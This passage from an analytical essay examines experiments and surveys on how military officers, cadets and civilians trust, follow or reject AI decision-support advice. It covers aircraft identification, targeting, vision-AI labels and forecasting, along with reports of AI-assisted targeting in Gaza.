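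Satisficing could matter even more for oversight, although Mintz and colleagues did not test machine advice. An analyst who settles for the first adequate option has less reason to look past the top entry on a ranked list. A civilian who compares every option might look further. If so, an experiment on the public would overestimate how careful officers are.

### The same questions about AI

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College worked on two surveys that allow a comparison on AI itself. The surveys used different scenarios as well as different respondents, so they are not a paired experiment in Kertzer's sense.

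In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,008 American adults in October 2022. They used a conjoint design, in which respondents rated descriptions of AI that varied in four features. The AI drove cars, guided armed drones, assisted in surgery, moderated social media or conducted police surveillance. It ran on its own, shared control with a person or left all control to the person. It was correct 85%, 90% or 99% of the time, and it was regulated by the government, private industry or its users. Respondents rated their support for using each AI and their trust in it on five-point scales, producing 5,040 ratings.

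A year later Lushenko ran a similar experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whose students the US military draws its generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes the scenario, a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an opponent of comparable strength. He varied nine features, including the purpose of the technology, how many civilians it killed and how many soldiers it saved, and kept the precision and autonomy scales from the research on the public. Each officer rated nine versions. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses and over 800 ratings. The many ratings help him estimate what these officers think, but he calls the officers a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

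Lushenko converted trust to a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing Kreps and colleagues' effects by four puts them on the same scale, on which 0.25 is one step of the original five-point question:

| Change in the AI system | Effect on public's trust | Effect on officers' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highest precision, compared with lowest | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Middle precision, compared with lowest | +0.02 | +0.03 |
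| Full autonomy, compared with shared control | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection, compared with strikes | Not tested | +0.07 |
| International regulation, compared with none | Not tested | +0.09 |
| One regulator, compared with another | No clear change | No clear change |

Officers and civilians respond to precision in nearly the same way. Both barely react to the step from lowest to middle precision and react much more to the step from middle to highest. This close match fits the view that the two groups respond alike, but precision is an easy test. Nobody has a reason to trust a system more because it makes more mistakes, so officers and civilians could agree here and still disagree about features whose value is debatable.

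Officers reacted to autonomy more than twice as strongly as the public did. The gap of about 0.05 is roughly twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Officers also trusted a system under full manual control less than one with shared control, a distinction that the public did not make. Officers may care more about human control because they answer for the results, but the difference could also come from the scenarios. The public's figure is an average over five uses of AI, only one of them military, and people may mind a fully autonomous drone more than a fully autonomous content filter. Officers' own trust fell furthest when the autonomous system carried out strikes. A study would have to give the public Lushenko's war scenarios to separate the two explanations.

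Kreps and colleagues found that regulation had no effect and Lushenko found a sizeable one, but their surveys compared different things. Kreps and colleagues varied who regulates and always described a regulator. Lushenko included systems with no regulation, and the lack of regulation lowered officers' trust. Officers hardly distinguished between American and international regulation (average trust was 0.66 and 0.67). Kreps and colleagues suspected that the public, too, might care whether regulation exists but not who regulates.

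The surveys do not allow a comparison of how the AI's purpose affects trust, because Kreps and colleagues did not distinguish lethal from non-lethal uses. Their closest comparison is between armed drones and self-driving cars, which showed no clear difference in trust. Lushenko cites earlier studies in which citizens and security analysts shared the officers' preference for non-lethal uses.

Civilian deaths had a larger effect than anything in the table. Officers' trust was 0.31 lower for the systems that killed the most civilians than for those that killed almost none. One officer would accept civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers." Kreps and colleagues' general survey about AI did not include civilian deaths, so it cannot show whether the public would accept the same trade-off. Operators face that trade-off constantly when they weigh a list of targets.

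Officers trusted AI slightly more than the public did. Kreps and colleagues' estimates imply that the public's average trust, across all the systems described, was about 0.57. The officers' average was about 0.64. Since 0.5 is neutral, both groups lean slightly towards trust, and the scepticism that Lushenko stresses is mostly a reaction to particular features. Military service might not explain any of the 0.07 gap. In the public survey, men trusted AI more than women did, and better-educated people trusted it more than others. War college students are mostly men with university degrees, so a demographic adjustment like Kertzer's would narrow the gap and might close it.

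Age seems to matter within the military as well. In November 2023 Lushenko repeated his survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. In the public survey, trust fell by 0.008 points on the five-point scale with each year of age. From age alone, that predicts that a 20-year-old cadet's trust would be 0.2 points higher than a 45-year-old officer's. This age trend does not explain why the cadets tolerated errors for the sake of the mission, which looks more like a difference in judgment.

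All of this concerns what people say about AI systems they have only read about. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of West Point cadets with the public bears more directly on oversight because, unlike either survey, it included wrong recommendations for participants to catch.

### Approving a system without trusting it

Kreps and colleagues found that the public's support for using AI exceeded its trust in AI in all five settings, which they call the trust paradox. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for armed drones and between 0.045 and 0.050 for the other three.

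These gaps are statistically solid but small. For armed drones, the average gap is about what would result if one rating in five put support a single step above trust and the other four put them level. Kreps and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why people support technology they distrust, and identified four beliefs that seemed to play a part: that others will use it anyway, that its benefits outweigh its risks, that it does the work efficiently and that it will improve. But these beliefs had nearly the same influence on trust as on support, so they help explain why people like or dislike a technology but leave open why support exceeds trust. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the second experiment did not test the paradox directly.

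Officers have another reason to approve AI they distrust. Lushenko notes that senior officers may have no choice but to adopt it if political leaders and their own superiors direct them to. One of his respondents wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", and added that this had to be weighed against the fact that AI is a big part of the future. That officer could plausibly sign off on a system while doubting it. It is unclear how many others would, because in the 2026 article Lushenko measured only trust and did not ask officers whether they would approve the system.

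He defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, which makes the gap hard to see. An officer who uses a system under orders but expects it to fail fits neither half of that definition well, yet commanders need to predict how such an officer will behave.

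## The case that military education makes better overseers

Kahn and colleagues recorded what people do when a machine gives them a wrong answer, which surveys of stated trust don't measure. In May 2025 they ran the aircraft task from the nine-country survey with 236 cadets at West Point, where students spend four years earning a degree and training to become US Army officers. The cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey.

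If education explains that result, armed forces can improve oversight by teaching their operators about AI, and rules that rely on trained people to catch errors look more reasonable. But more lessons about AI might achieve little if the cadets were better at recognising aircraft or already different before they enrolled.

### Predictions in both directions

Kahn and colleagues did not assume that cadets would do better. They thought officers might rely on machines more than civilians do, because speed matters in war and because people who know their own limits may welcome a system that is supposed to be accurate. The average officer may also lack the technical training to see where AI goes wrong.

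On the other side, every West Point cadet, including those who study English, learns about military technology and how to make decisions with it. Cadets also expect to use these systems in combat, so they have a motive to learn to use them properly. The academy teaches all of them the basics of AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues therefore tested both possibilities. For algorithm aversion, they predicted only that cadets would show less of it, because military training gets people used to decision-support systems.

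### Two groups of 22-year-olds

The cadets were all taking an introductory course in international relations, which is compulsory and so draws students from every subject. The course director emailed 529 students, and 236 completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. To make the civilian group comparable, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The two groups' average ages were about 22 and 23.

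The cadets knew much more about AI. Of the 236 cadets, 33 got both quiz questions right, which almost nobody in the original survey had managed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average AI background was 0.41 and the young civilians' was 0.25. Their overall trust in AI was almost the same (0.61 and 0.59), but they differed on the statements behind that score. The table gives the share of each group that agreed minus the share that disagreed:

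| Statement about AI | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +72.5 | +87.7 |
| It is exciting | +61.6 | +79.5 |
| It is dangerous | +16.2 | +36.2 |
| It is sinister | +6.9 | −32.8 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | +26.6 | −6.9 |

Cadets were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than civilians were. The last row is the most relevant to oversight, because someone who doubts that AI is more accurate than people has a reason to check it. But these are opinions about AI in general, and the civilians gave theirs three years earlier.

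### One set of errors, two pairs of percentages

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, and they report two sets of error rates that look inconsistent. In one, the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. In the other, the rates are 18.2% and 8.3%.

The first pair divides the errors by all the easier rounds with an AI adviser. But the AI was right in about half of those rounds, and nobody can follow wrong advice when the advice is right. Dividing by only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates:

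| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with an AI adviser | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| The same, adjusted for measured traits | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The bottom row comes from a regression that controls for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. It shows how often a person will defer to the machine when it is wrong, which is what a commander would want to know.

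Even that rate includes people whose first answer was wrong, so they had no right answer to abandon. If first answers in these rounds were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), the AI led cadets to abandon about one right answer in ten and the public about one in three. By this measure, the cadets' advantage is larger than either published pair of figures suggests.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the cadets made only 20 of these errors. In the regression, their estimated odds of following wrong advice were 61% lower than the public's, with a margin of error from 19% to 81%. A simpler version of the model gives a gap of 10.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 18. It is fairly clear that, of these two groups, the cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice, but a planner could not use the estimate to predict how many errors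 a unit of such people would let through.

An AI's error can also go uncorrected when the operator independently makes the same mistake, because nothing prompts a second look. Based again on the practice scores, cadets would have ended with the wrong answer in about three of every ten rounds in which the AI was wrong, and the public in about two of every three. In most of those failures, the person and the AI would have made the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues' measure of automation bias excludes these cases, but in targeting, the strike would still go ahead. Practice at recognising aircraft would help prevent such failures, while lessons about AI would do little.

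### The figures for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of the easier rounds and cadets did so in 44.4%. They conclude that cadets were just as averse to algorithms as civilians, contrary to their prediction, and that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

The counts behind these percentages are too high to support that reading. The public's 718 rejections make up about 90% of the roughly 800 rounds in which the AI was right, and the cadets' 229 make up about 89% of roughly 258. In this task, people can reject correct advice only if their own first answer was wrong. If all 229 rejections were genuine, the cadets' first answers were wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, although they had just identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice.

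This is probably because of how Kahn and colleagues defined following the advice. They counted people as following it only if they switched their answer to match. Anyone who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed therefore seems to have counted as rejecting the AI. The researchers acknowledge a different weakness in the measure, that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the system.

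A rough adjustment favors the researchers' original prediction. Subtracting the supposed rejections leaves about 30 rounds in which cadets switched to correct advice and about 80 in which the public did. If practice scores are a fair guide, correct advice contradicted the cadets in about 60 rounds and the public in about 380. Cadets would then have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the public about four fifths.

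These estimates are fragile. If the AI was right in ten more or ten fewer of the cadets' rounds, their 30 would become 40 or 20. The public's numbers are also odd. People whose first answers are little better than guesses should switch to right and wrong advice about equally often, yet on these counts they switched to wrong advice nearly twice as often. The safest conclusion is that the experiment has not shown the two groups to be equally averse. Kahn and colleagues therefore lack good evidence for another of their conclusions, that education which reduces automation bias does not affect algorithm aversion.

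### Why cadets paid attention to testing

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser sounded well tested and in 4.6% when it sounded poorly tested. For young civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the rates in this comparison, without explaining the gap. Both sets of figures show cadets switching around 40% less than civilians. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to cadets.

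Kahn and colleagues connect this to West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", which means expecting from a system what its record supports. That may be right, but skill at the task would produce the same pattern without any lessons about AI. In a task with two possible answers, an adviser who disagrees with you is more likely to be right than you are only if

*p* > *a*,

where *p* is the adviser's accuracy and *a* is your own, and the two of you err independently. Suppose that everyone believes a tested adviser is right 90% of the time and an untested one 65%. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should give way to the tested adviser and overrule the untested one. A civilian who is right 52% of the time should give way to both. The cadet would appear to heed the evidence about testing and the civilian to ignore it, although both would be reasoning correctly from the same beliefs.

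The original survey offers some support for this explanation. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with low practice scores switched about equally often however the survey described the AI. People with perfect practice scores switched about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for a poorly tested one. They were members of the public, so people can react to the label without a military education. The difference was larger among cadets, which could reflect their training or the luck behind many of the public's perfect scores.

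Skill could still explain part of the gap between cadets and civilians, even though the gap remains when the regression controls for practice scores. Luck accounted for most of the variation in the young civilians' scores, as it had in the original survey, so controlling for the scores removes only part of the effect of skill. In the original survey, each extra correct practice answer was associated with about one percentage point less switching after AI advice. Cadets averaged 1.25 more correct answers, which at face value explains only about 1.4 points of the nine-point gap in switching. The true share is larger if skill affects switching and the scores capture little of it.

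The adviser labeled well tested was again no more accurate than the other, so reacting to the label is not the same as good oversight either. An operator who relies on such labels will be only as well calibrated as the software's test reports.

### What AI knowledge does not explain

The most specific version of the education argument is that cadets use AI better because they know more about it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who know a little about AI tend to be overconfident, and Kahn and colleagues place cadets past that stage.

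That reading fits poorly with the curve. The formula fitted to the original survey put the peak of reliance at an AI background of about 0.42, and the cadets' average is 0.41. Taken literally, the formula predicts that cadets should switch about as often as anyone. The comparison is rough because Kahn and colleagues weighted the parts of the score differently the second time and added whether someone had a technical degree. In the original averages without statistical controls, reliance peaked much earlier, which fits their reading better. Still, the evidence doesn't show that the curve predicted the result.

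The regression gives more direct evidence. Once it separates cadets from civilians, AI background has no detectable relation to following wrong advice, and neither do trust in AI, age or sex. If AI knowledge had protected the cadets, adjusting for it should have shrunk the gap, but the gap is about ten points with or without adjustment. Defenders of the education explanation could reply that the regression looks for a straight-line relation and would miss one that rises and then falls. They could also say that two quiz questions and a list of familiar applications measure little of what West Point teaches, such as when to override a system. Both replies are fair, but neither identifies what made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice.

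### Three years, nine countries and an email from the course director

The two groups differed in much besides military education.

The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its tail does not depend on technology. This is a sound point about the aircraft, but the experiment also measures how people respond to an AI, and three years of using chatbots could easily change that. They also argue that the average person's knowledge of AI may not have changed much, especially outside the United States. This fits poorly with their own remark that some of the cadets' greater familiarity must come from the spread of AI tools since 2022. Finally, they say that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups, which assumes what the comparison is supposed to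 establish.

The delay could bias the result in either direction. If the public has since picked up a little knowledge and become overconfident, a civilian sample from 2025 would have made more errors, and the cadets' lead would be larger. If people have instead learned from chatbots' mistakes to check what they read, the lead would be smaller.

The cadets also came from one country, while the civilians came from nine, with fewer than 80 people per country if they were evenly spread. The regression has no term for country, so some of what looks like the effect of West Point could be the effect of being American. Comparing cadets only with young Americans would have removed this doubt but left a much smaller sample.

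The groups' different sex ratios are a lesser worry. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. In the original survey, women switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men after AI advice, so the different ratios account for roughly one point of the nine-point gap in switching. The regression on errors also adjusts for sex.

Fewer than half of the cadets who got the email completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more conscientious ones. That could have made the academy's result look better, but it probably does not explain the whole difference. Even if the other cadets would have followed wrong advice as often as the public did, the rate for the whole course would be about 14%, still four points below the public's.

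Effort is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap between the cadets and the civilians. The practice rounds had clear pictures and no time limit, and respondents had just learned which features to look for, yet the young civilians got 52% right, about what they would have scored by guessing. Many of them may have clicked through without studying the aircraft. The cadets took part at the request of the person running their course and received a small reward in marks. Someone who hasn't looked properly at the picture has little reason to defend an answer and will readily accept wrong advice. A soldier on duty is probably more attentive than someone filling in an online survey, so a difference in effort would be a reason to expect professionals to do better than the public in general, but not a reason to credit their education.

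### Selection or socialisation

If the cadets' advantage is real and has to do with the military, it could still arise because the academy attracts and admits people who already differ from their peers (selection) or because life and teaching there change them (socialisation). Only socialisation supports the claim that military education makes better overseers.

Scholars have argued for years over whether selection or military education explains soldiers' views on war. *The Character and Origins of Military Attitudes on the Use of Force* (Jost, Meshkin and Schub 2022) examines this question, and Jost's working papers include a draft whose title attributes those attitudes to selection. Kahn and colleagues cite the 2022 article to justify studying cadets. But if selection explains what military people think about force, it might also explain how they treat a machine's advice.

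Recruits can also differ from civilians before any training. *Attitudes and opportunities* (2008) compared American high school seniors with students about to start at the US Naval Academy, to separate self-selection from anticipatory socialisation, the adoption of a group's outlook before joining it. A teenager who has spent two years preparing for an officer's career may arrive already careful about orders, procedures and being sure of a target.

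Bell's research is better evidence that an academy can change people. Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, studied officer training at West Point and in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), the part-time programme at civilian universities. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, summarises the results and adds a third route to becoming an officer, the Army's three-month Officer Candidate School. He surveyed 1,126 trainees at the start or end of their programmes and asked, among other things, whether they would risk their own unit's safety to limit civilian deaths. At the start, trainees on all three routes were generally ambivalent or put their unit first. By the end, West Point cadets put civilians ahead of their own unit, while trainees in ROTC and Officer Candidate School had changed little or not at all. A comparison group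 of civilian students did not change during university.

This design addresses much of what the aircraft comparison cannot. If selection alone explained the difference, it would already be present when students arrived, and ordinary growing up would change the civilian students too. Some of the shift could still come from dropouts, since Bell's trainees at the end of a programme were not necessarily the same group that started it. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless West Point changed its cadets.

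Bell also surveyed veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who led their units. The veterans reported that officers from West Point enforced the laws of war more often than other officers did, but that both groups enforced general rules about equally. This makes it less likely that West Point officers were simply stricter. Selection could still explain the difference, since officers do not choose their route to a commission at random.

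However, an academy could instil values about civilian deaths without improving the attention and skill needed to spot a wrong recommendation. Bell's findings also suggest that intensity matters, because the part-time and three-month programmes taught the same principles as West Point in fewer hours and had little effect on the hardest choice he posed. If the same is true of AI oversight, a short course before deployment would not achieve what four years at an academy do.

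Both explanations could be true. Horowitz and Stam (2012) argued that early experiences, especially military service, shape how political leaders later judge the use of force, and people who seek out such experiences are also unusual to begin with. A military that wants fewer errors needs to know how much each factor contributes. If selection explains a large share of the difference, that would favour screening operators for the job. If skill does, that would favour more practice with images of vehicles and aircraft. Only the remaining share would justify spending the same money on AI education. Separating these effects would take repeated measurements of the same cadets or random assignment to training. Kahn and colleagues had neither, and they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

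### From cadets to serving officers

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) was less cautious and presented the result as an effect of training. However, nobody measured the cadets before they were trained. In the article, Horowitz says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" and treats it as a model for the rest of the force.

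That concession limits what the experiment can show about people now on duty. Most serving officers left training before AI entered the curriculum, and many of the people who operate radars and sort images are enlisted. In Lushenko's surveys, cadets trusted AI more than senior officers did, which is another reason not to generalize from one generation to another. Kahn and colleagues therefore call for repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches and officers in mid-career or later.

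West Point itself also shows little confidence that today's leaders will catch errors. *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know*, published by the academy's Modern War Institute, warns of "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders who receive information quickly may assume that the machine has already checked it and move on. The article describes this danger but does not measure it, and the cadets' survey largely lacked the condition that causes it, too much information arriving too fast. Cadets had seven or ten seconds for a first look, but they saw one aircraft at a time, and the survey then reminded them of their answer and asked for a final one. The median cadet finished the whole survey, including the questionnaire, in 12 minutes.

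Like the original survey, the experiment could not detect errors of omission or show how a long run of good advice affects vigilance. Cadets who resist poor advice over ten rounds may become less watchful after a thousand good recommendations, and it is unclear whether their education would protect them.

The result therefore counts against the claim that military people are bound to defer to machines more than civilians do. The cadets had been through basic training and were heading for careers that prize speed, yet they deferred less. The result is weaker evidence that education was the cause, and it is little evidence of how often a serving targeting officer would accept a wrong recommendation. Serving personnel may not share the cadets' apparent balance. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.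 The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias.

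## The case that professionals reject machine advice too readily

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the Israeli study by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, had more than eight times as many military participants as the West Point experiment, and they worked with a copy of a real targeting system instead of pictures of aircraft.

Its result supports a less common worry, that officers will turn down advice that would have improved their decisions. They may do so because they trust their own judgment or expect to be blamed if the machine is wrong. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume, frequently without evidence, that people will rubber-stamp AI targets. Shereshevsky adds that people are often reluctant to rely on machines in high-risk settings. If that is true of officers, training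 that only warns them against automation bias could make them worse overseers.

### Two experiments on a copy of a targeting system

Shandler, Shereshevsky and Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They then gave military personnel simulated scenarios in which the intelligence on a target came from either the system or human analysts. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they suggested that officers might defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might fall back on human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who would be accountable.

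Participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers recommended them than when an AI did. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In the second experiment, participants also saw three pieces of source data behind the recommendation, according to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post about the study. Features like this, which show why a system recommends something, are called explainable AI.

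Shereshevsky reports that the extra information eliminated the gap between the two sources, while the paper's abstract claims only that it reduced the aversion. This difference matters less than it seems, because a small remaining gap could easily have gone unnoticed. If the 2,015 participants were split evenly between two experiments and two sources, and each made one decision, the margin of error on each gap would be about six points either way, enough to hide a gap of four points. A gap can also close because people approve fewer of the analysts' targets rather than more of the machine's, which would not mean that they had come to rely more on the machine.

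Personal traits also affected the answers. According to the same reader's summary, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. To predict how many strikes its officers would approve, an armed force would therefore need to know about the officers as well as the software.

### When refusing a strike is reasonable

Officers who approve fewer strikes based on machine intelligence than on human intelligence are not necessarily rejecting good advice. A researcher can show algorithm aversion only where some answers are better than others, as in the aircraft task. Shandler and colleagues set out to measure deference, and competent officers may disagree about whether to strike a suspected militant in a crowded building.

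The link with collateral damage also has an innocent explanation. Let *V* be the military value of destroying a real target, *C* the harm to civilians, and *q* the officer's belief that the target is real. If nothing else mattered, the officer should approve the strike only if

*q* × *V* > *C*.

Suppose an officer thinks that human analysts are right 90% of the time and the system 80%. When *C* is 30% of *V*, both percentages exceed that ratio, so she approves targets from either source. When *C* is 85% of *V*, she approves only the human analyst's target. She would seem to become averse to machines as the stakes rose, although her opinion of the system never changed. The legal rule on proportionality requires a similar comparison, since it prohibits civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

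That officer is making a mistake only if 80% is too low an estimate of the system, and approval rates cannot show whether it is. Critics could fairly reply that participants had no good reason to rate a machine below an analyst. But an officer who has worked with analysts for years and has never seen the system's record has some reason to prefer what she knows. The gap also shrank when participants saw the source data, which fits this explanation, since it matters less who found the evidence when she can read it herself.

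Shereshevsky also reports finding no evidence of automation bias, but the comparison supports only the narrower claim that intelligence was not more persuasive because it came from a machine. People can rely too much on a machine while relying even more on humans. For example, if one target in five were wrong whichever source supplied it, and officers approved 95% of the analysts' targets and 90% of the system's, they would show a preference for humans and still let through at least half of the machine's errors.

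Still, the narrower claim counts against the argument, common among legal writers, that people will defer to AI because it looks objective. A large group of military personnel did the opposite, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Accounts of the war in Gaza describe very different behaviour. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. According to Responsible Statecraft, a similar system, the Gospel, picked out houses that militants used. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by another reader under Schneier's post, repeats the best-known details: Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks, and operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as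 little as 20 seconds.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, discusses similar claims of checks lasting under a minute. It attributes such short checks to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Serhan (2024) also reported in *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* that Israeli officers said they sometimes deferred to programs that suggested targets.

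The Israeli military disputed this picture, saying that the magazine behind the reports on Lavender and the Gospel had exaggerated the role of both. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, describes a slower process in which legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets and a commander decides. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, calls the Gospel a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. His description does not show how often they do so.

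If some officers did approve targets in 20 seconds, this would not contradict the experiments. Nobody has published how long the same officers spent on targets that human analysts had found, so the 20 seconds can't show whether they treated the machine's targets differently. Participants in the experiments also had no queue of targets to clear. Checking 37,000 targets takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. An officer who would prefer a human analyst's judgment may still approve the machine's target if her unit cannot spare the 20 minutes and nobody offers her an analyst.

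Officers on duty may also lack the cues that made participants cautious. Aversion was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and the scenario told participants how high it would be. In Gaza, according to people quoted by the NZ Herald, software also estimated civilian harm by combining image recognition on drone footage with counts of smartphones connecting to cell towers. If an estimate was too low, officers would have lost that reason for caution. The newspaper also reported that the intelligence senior leaders received did not say how it had been derived, and commanders cannot be averse to machine advice if they don't know it came from a machine.

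The number of targets may matter more than any officer's scepticism. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 60% of the first group and only 40% of the second, they would approve 60 strikes a year on the analysts' targets and 7,300 on the machine's. Shereshevsky therefore worries that armies could cause far more destruction without breaking the law. This part of the argument is theoretical, and it remains unclear whether armies would destroy less without such systems.

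Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes a harsher argument, that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If that is right, it mattered little whether officers trusted the system, because they approved strikes for the record. Experiments on judgment would then have little to do with what happened.

### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

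Unlike the Israeli experiment, an Australian one had a correct answer in every trial. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested 81 trainee officers from the army, navy and air force at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner who used a remote weapon, from a shelter 500 metres away, to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The area held armed civilians as well as enemy fighters, and the cadets could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

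They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone), and the cadet clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. Some clips carried labels like those of vision AI, software that draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them. The labels were correct, wrong or absent. In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage and tested 27 others:

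| Correct decisions | Clear footage | Darkened and blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |

(The paper assigns the first three rows to one of its two sets of clips, but they average out to the accuracy for all clips.)

Cadets did as well with wrong labels as with correct ones, which is evidence that they neither obeyed the software nor benefited from it. But the experiment was small. The second round had about 108 decisions per label condition, so the margin of error on the difference between correct and wrong labels was roughly 12 points. The experiment could have missed a substantial effect in poor visibility, where the researchers most expected one. Cadets in that round also reported that the labels affected them more.

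The paper's conclusion that the cadets hesitated to shoot seems to be mistaken. It reports that, in the clear footage, they decided correctly 96.1% of the time when holding fire was right and 68.9% of the time when shooting was right. Half the possible clips showed an armed person, so these figures would imply an overall accuracy of about 82%, well above the 77.6% reported. The figures do match the reported accuracy if they instead mean that 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were right. If so, the cadets shot the stranger in nearly four out of ten clear clips where he or she was unarmed, and in about half of such clips when the footage was poor.

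The camera caused most of these mistakes. The researchers chose one with an unusual shape because unfamiliar objects turn up in real operations. For clear footage with wrong labels, their model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision when a person in uniform carried a rifle and a 32% chance when the same person carried the camera. Replacing the wrong labels with correct ones did not change the estimate for the camera, even though the cadets badly needed help with that object.

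This is the experiment's strongest support for the claim that professionals ignore useful advice, but the cadets had good reason to ignore the labels. Half of the labels were wrong. The briefing had warned the cadets about this, as the same team notes in a companion article, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the system after noticing a first mistake. Ignoring a source that is wrong half the time is calibrated reliance. The researchers suggest setting the AI's reliability at 80% in future experiments.

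Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people reject the advice because they prefer what they see for themselves to the output of an unfamiliar technology, even when they think the technology is probably accurate. The cadets' confidence fits this explanation. They remained overwhelmingly sure of even their wrong decisions, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

### Forecasters who discounted everyone

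Intelligence analysts usually judge probabilities rather than pictures. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 members of the public recruited online. The professionals made forecasts at work more often. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events. The researchers then showed everyone the same numerical advice, attributing it either to an algorithm or to other people, and let them revise their answers.

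The researchers measured how far people moved with a quantity called weight on advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

A forecaster who begins at 40%, hears 20% and settles on 34% has moved 30% of the way to the advice, which is a weight on advice of 0.3. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. A person who hears from one randomly chosen stranger should generally aim for about 0.5, because averaging two independent guesses cancels part of the error in each. In most studies, people's weight on advice is only 0.30 to 0.35.

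Members of the public gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, a pattern Logg and colleagues had also found in their earlier experiments and call algorithm appreciation. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% people usually give advice. Their forecasts were about as accurate as the public's when the advice came from people, but less accurate when it came from an algorithm, because the public had given that advice more weight.

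The finding on weight is fairly solid, although there were only 70 professionals, 67 of them men, and they differed from the online group in more than expertise. The finding on accuracy is much weaker, because it depends on three events. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2:

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
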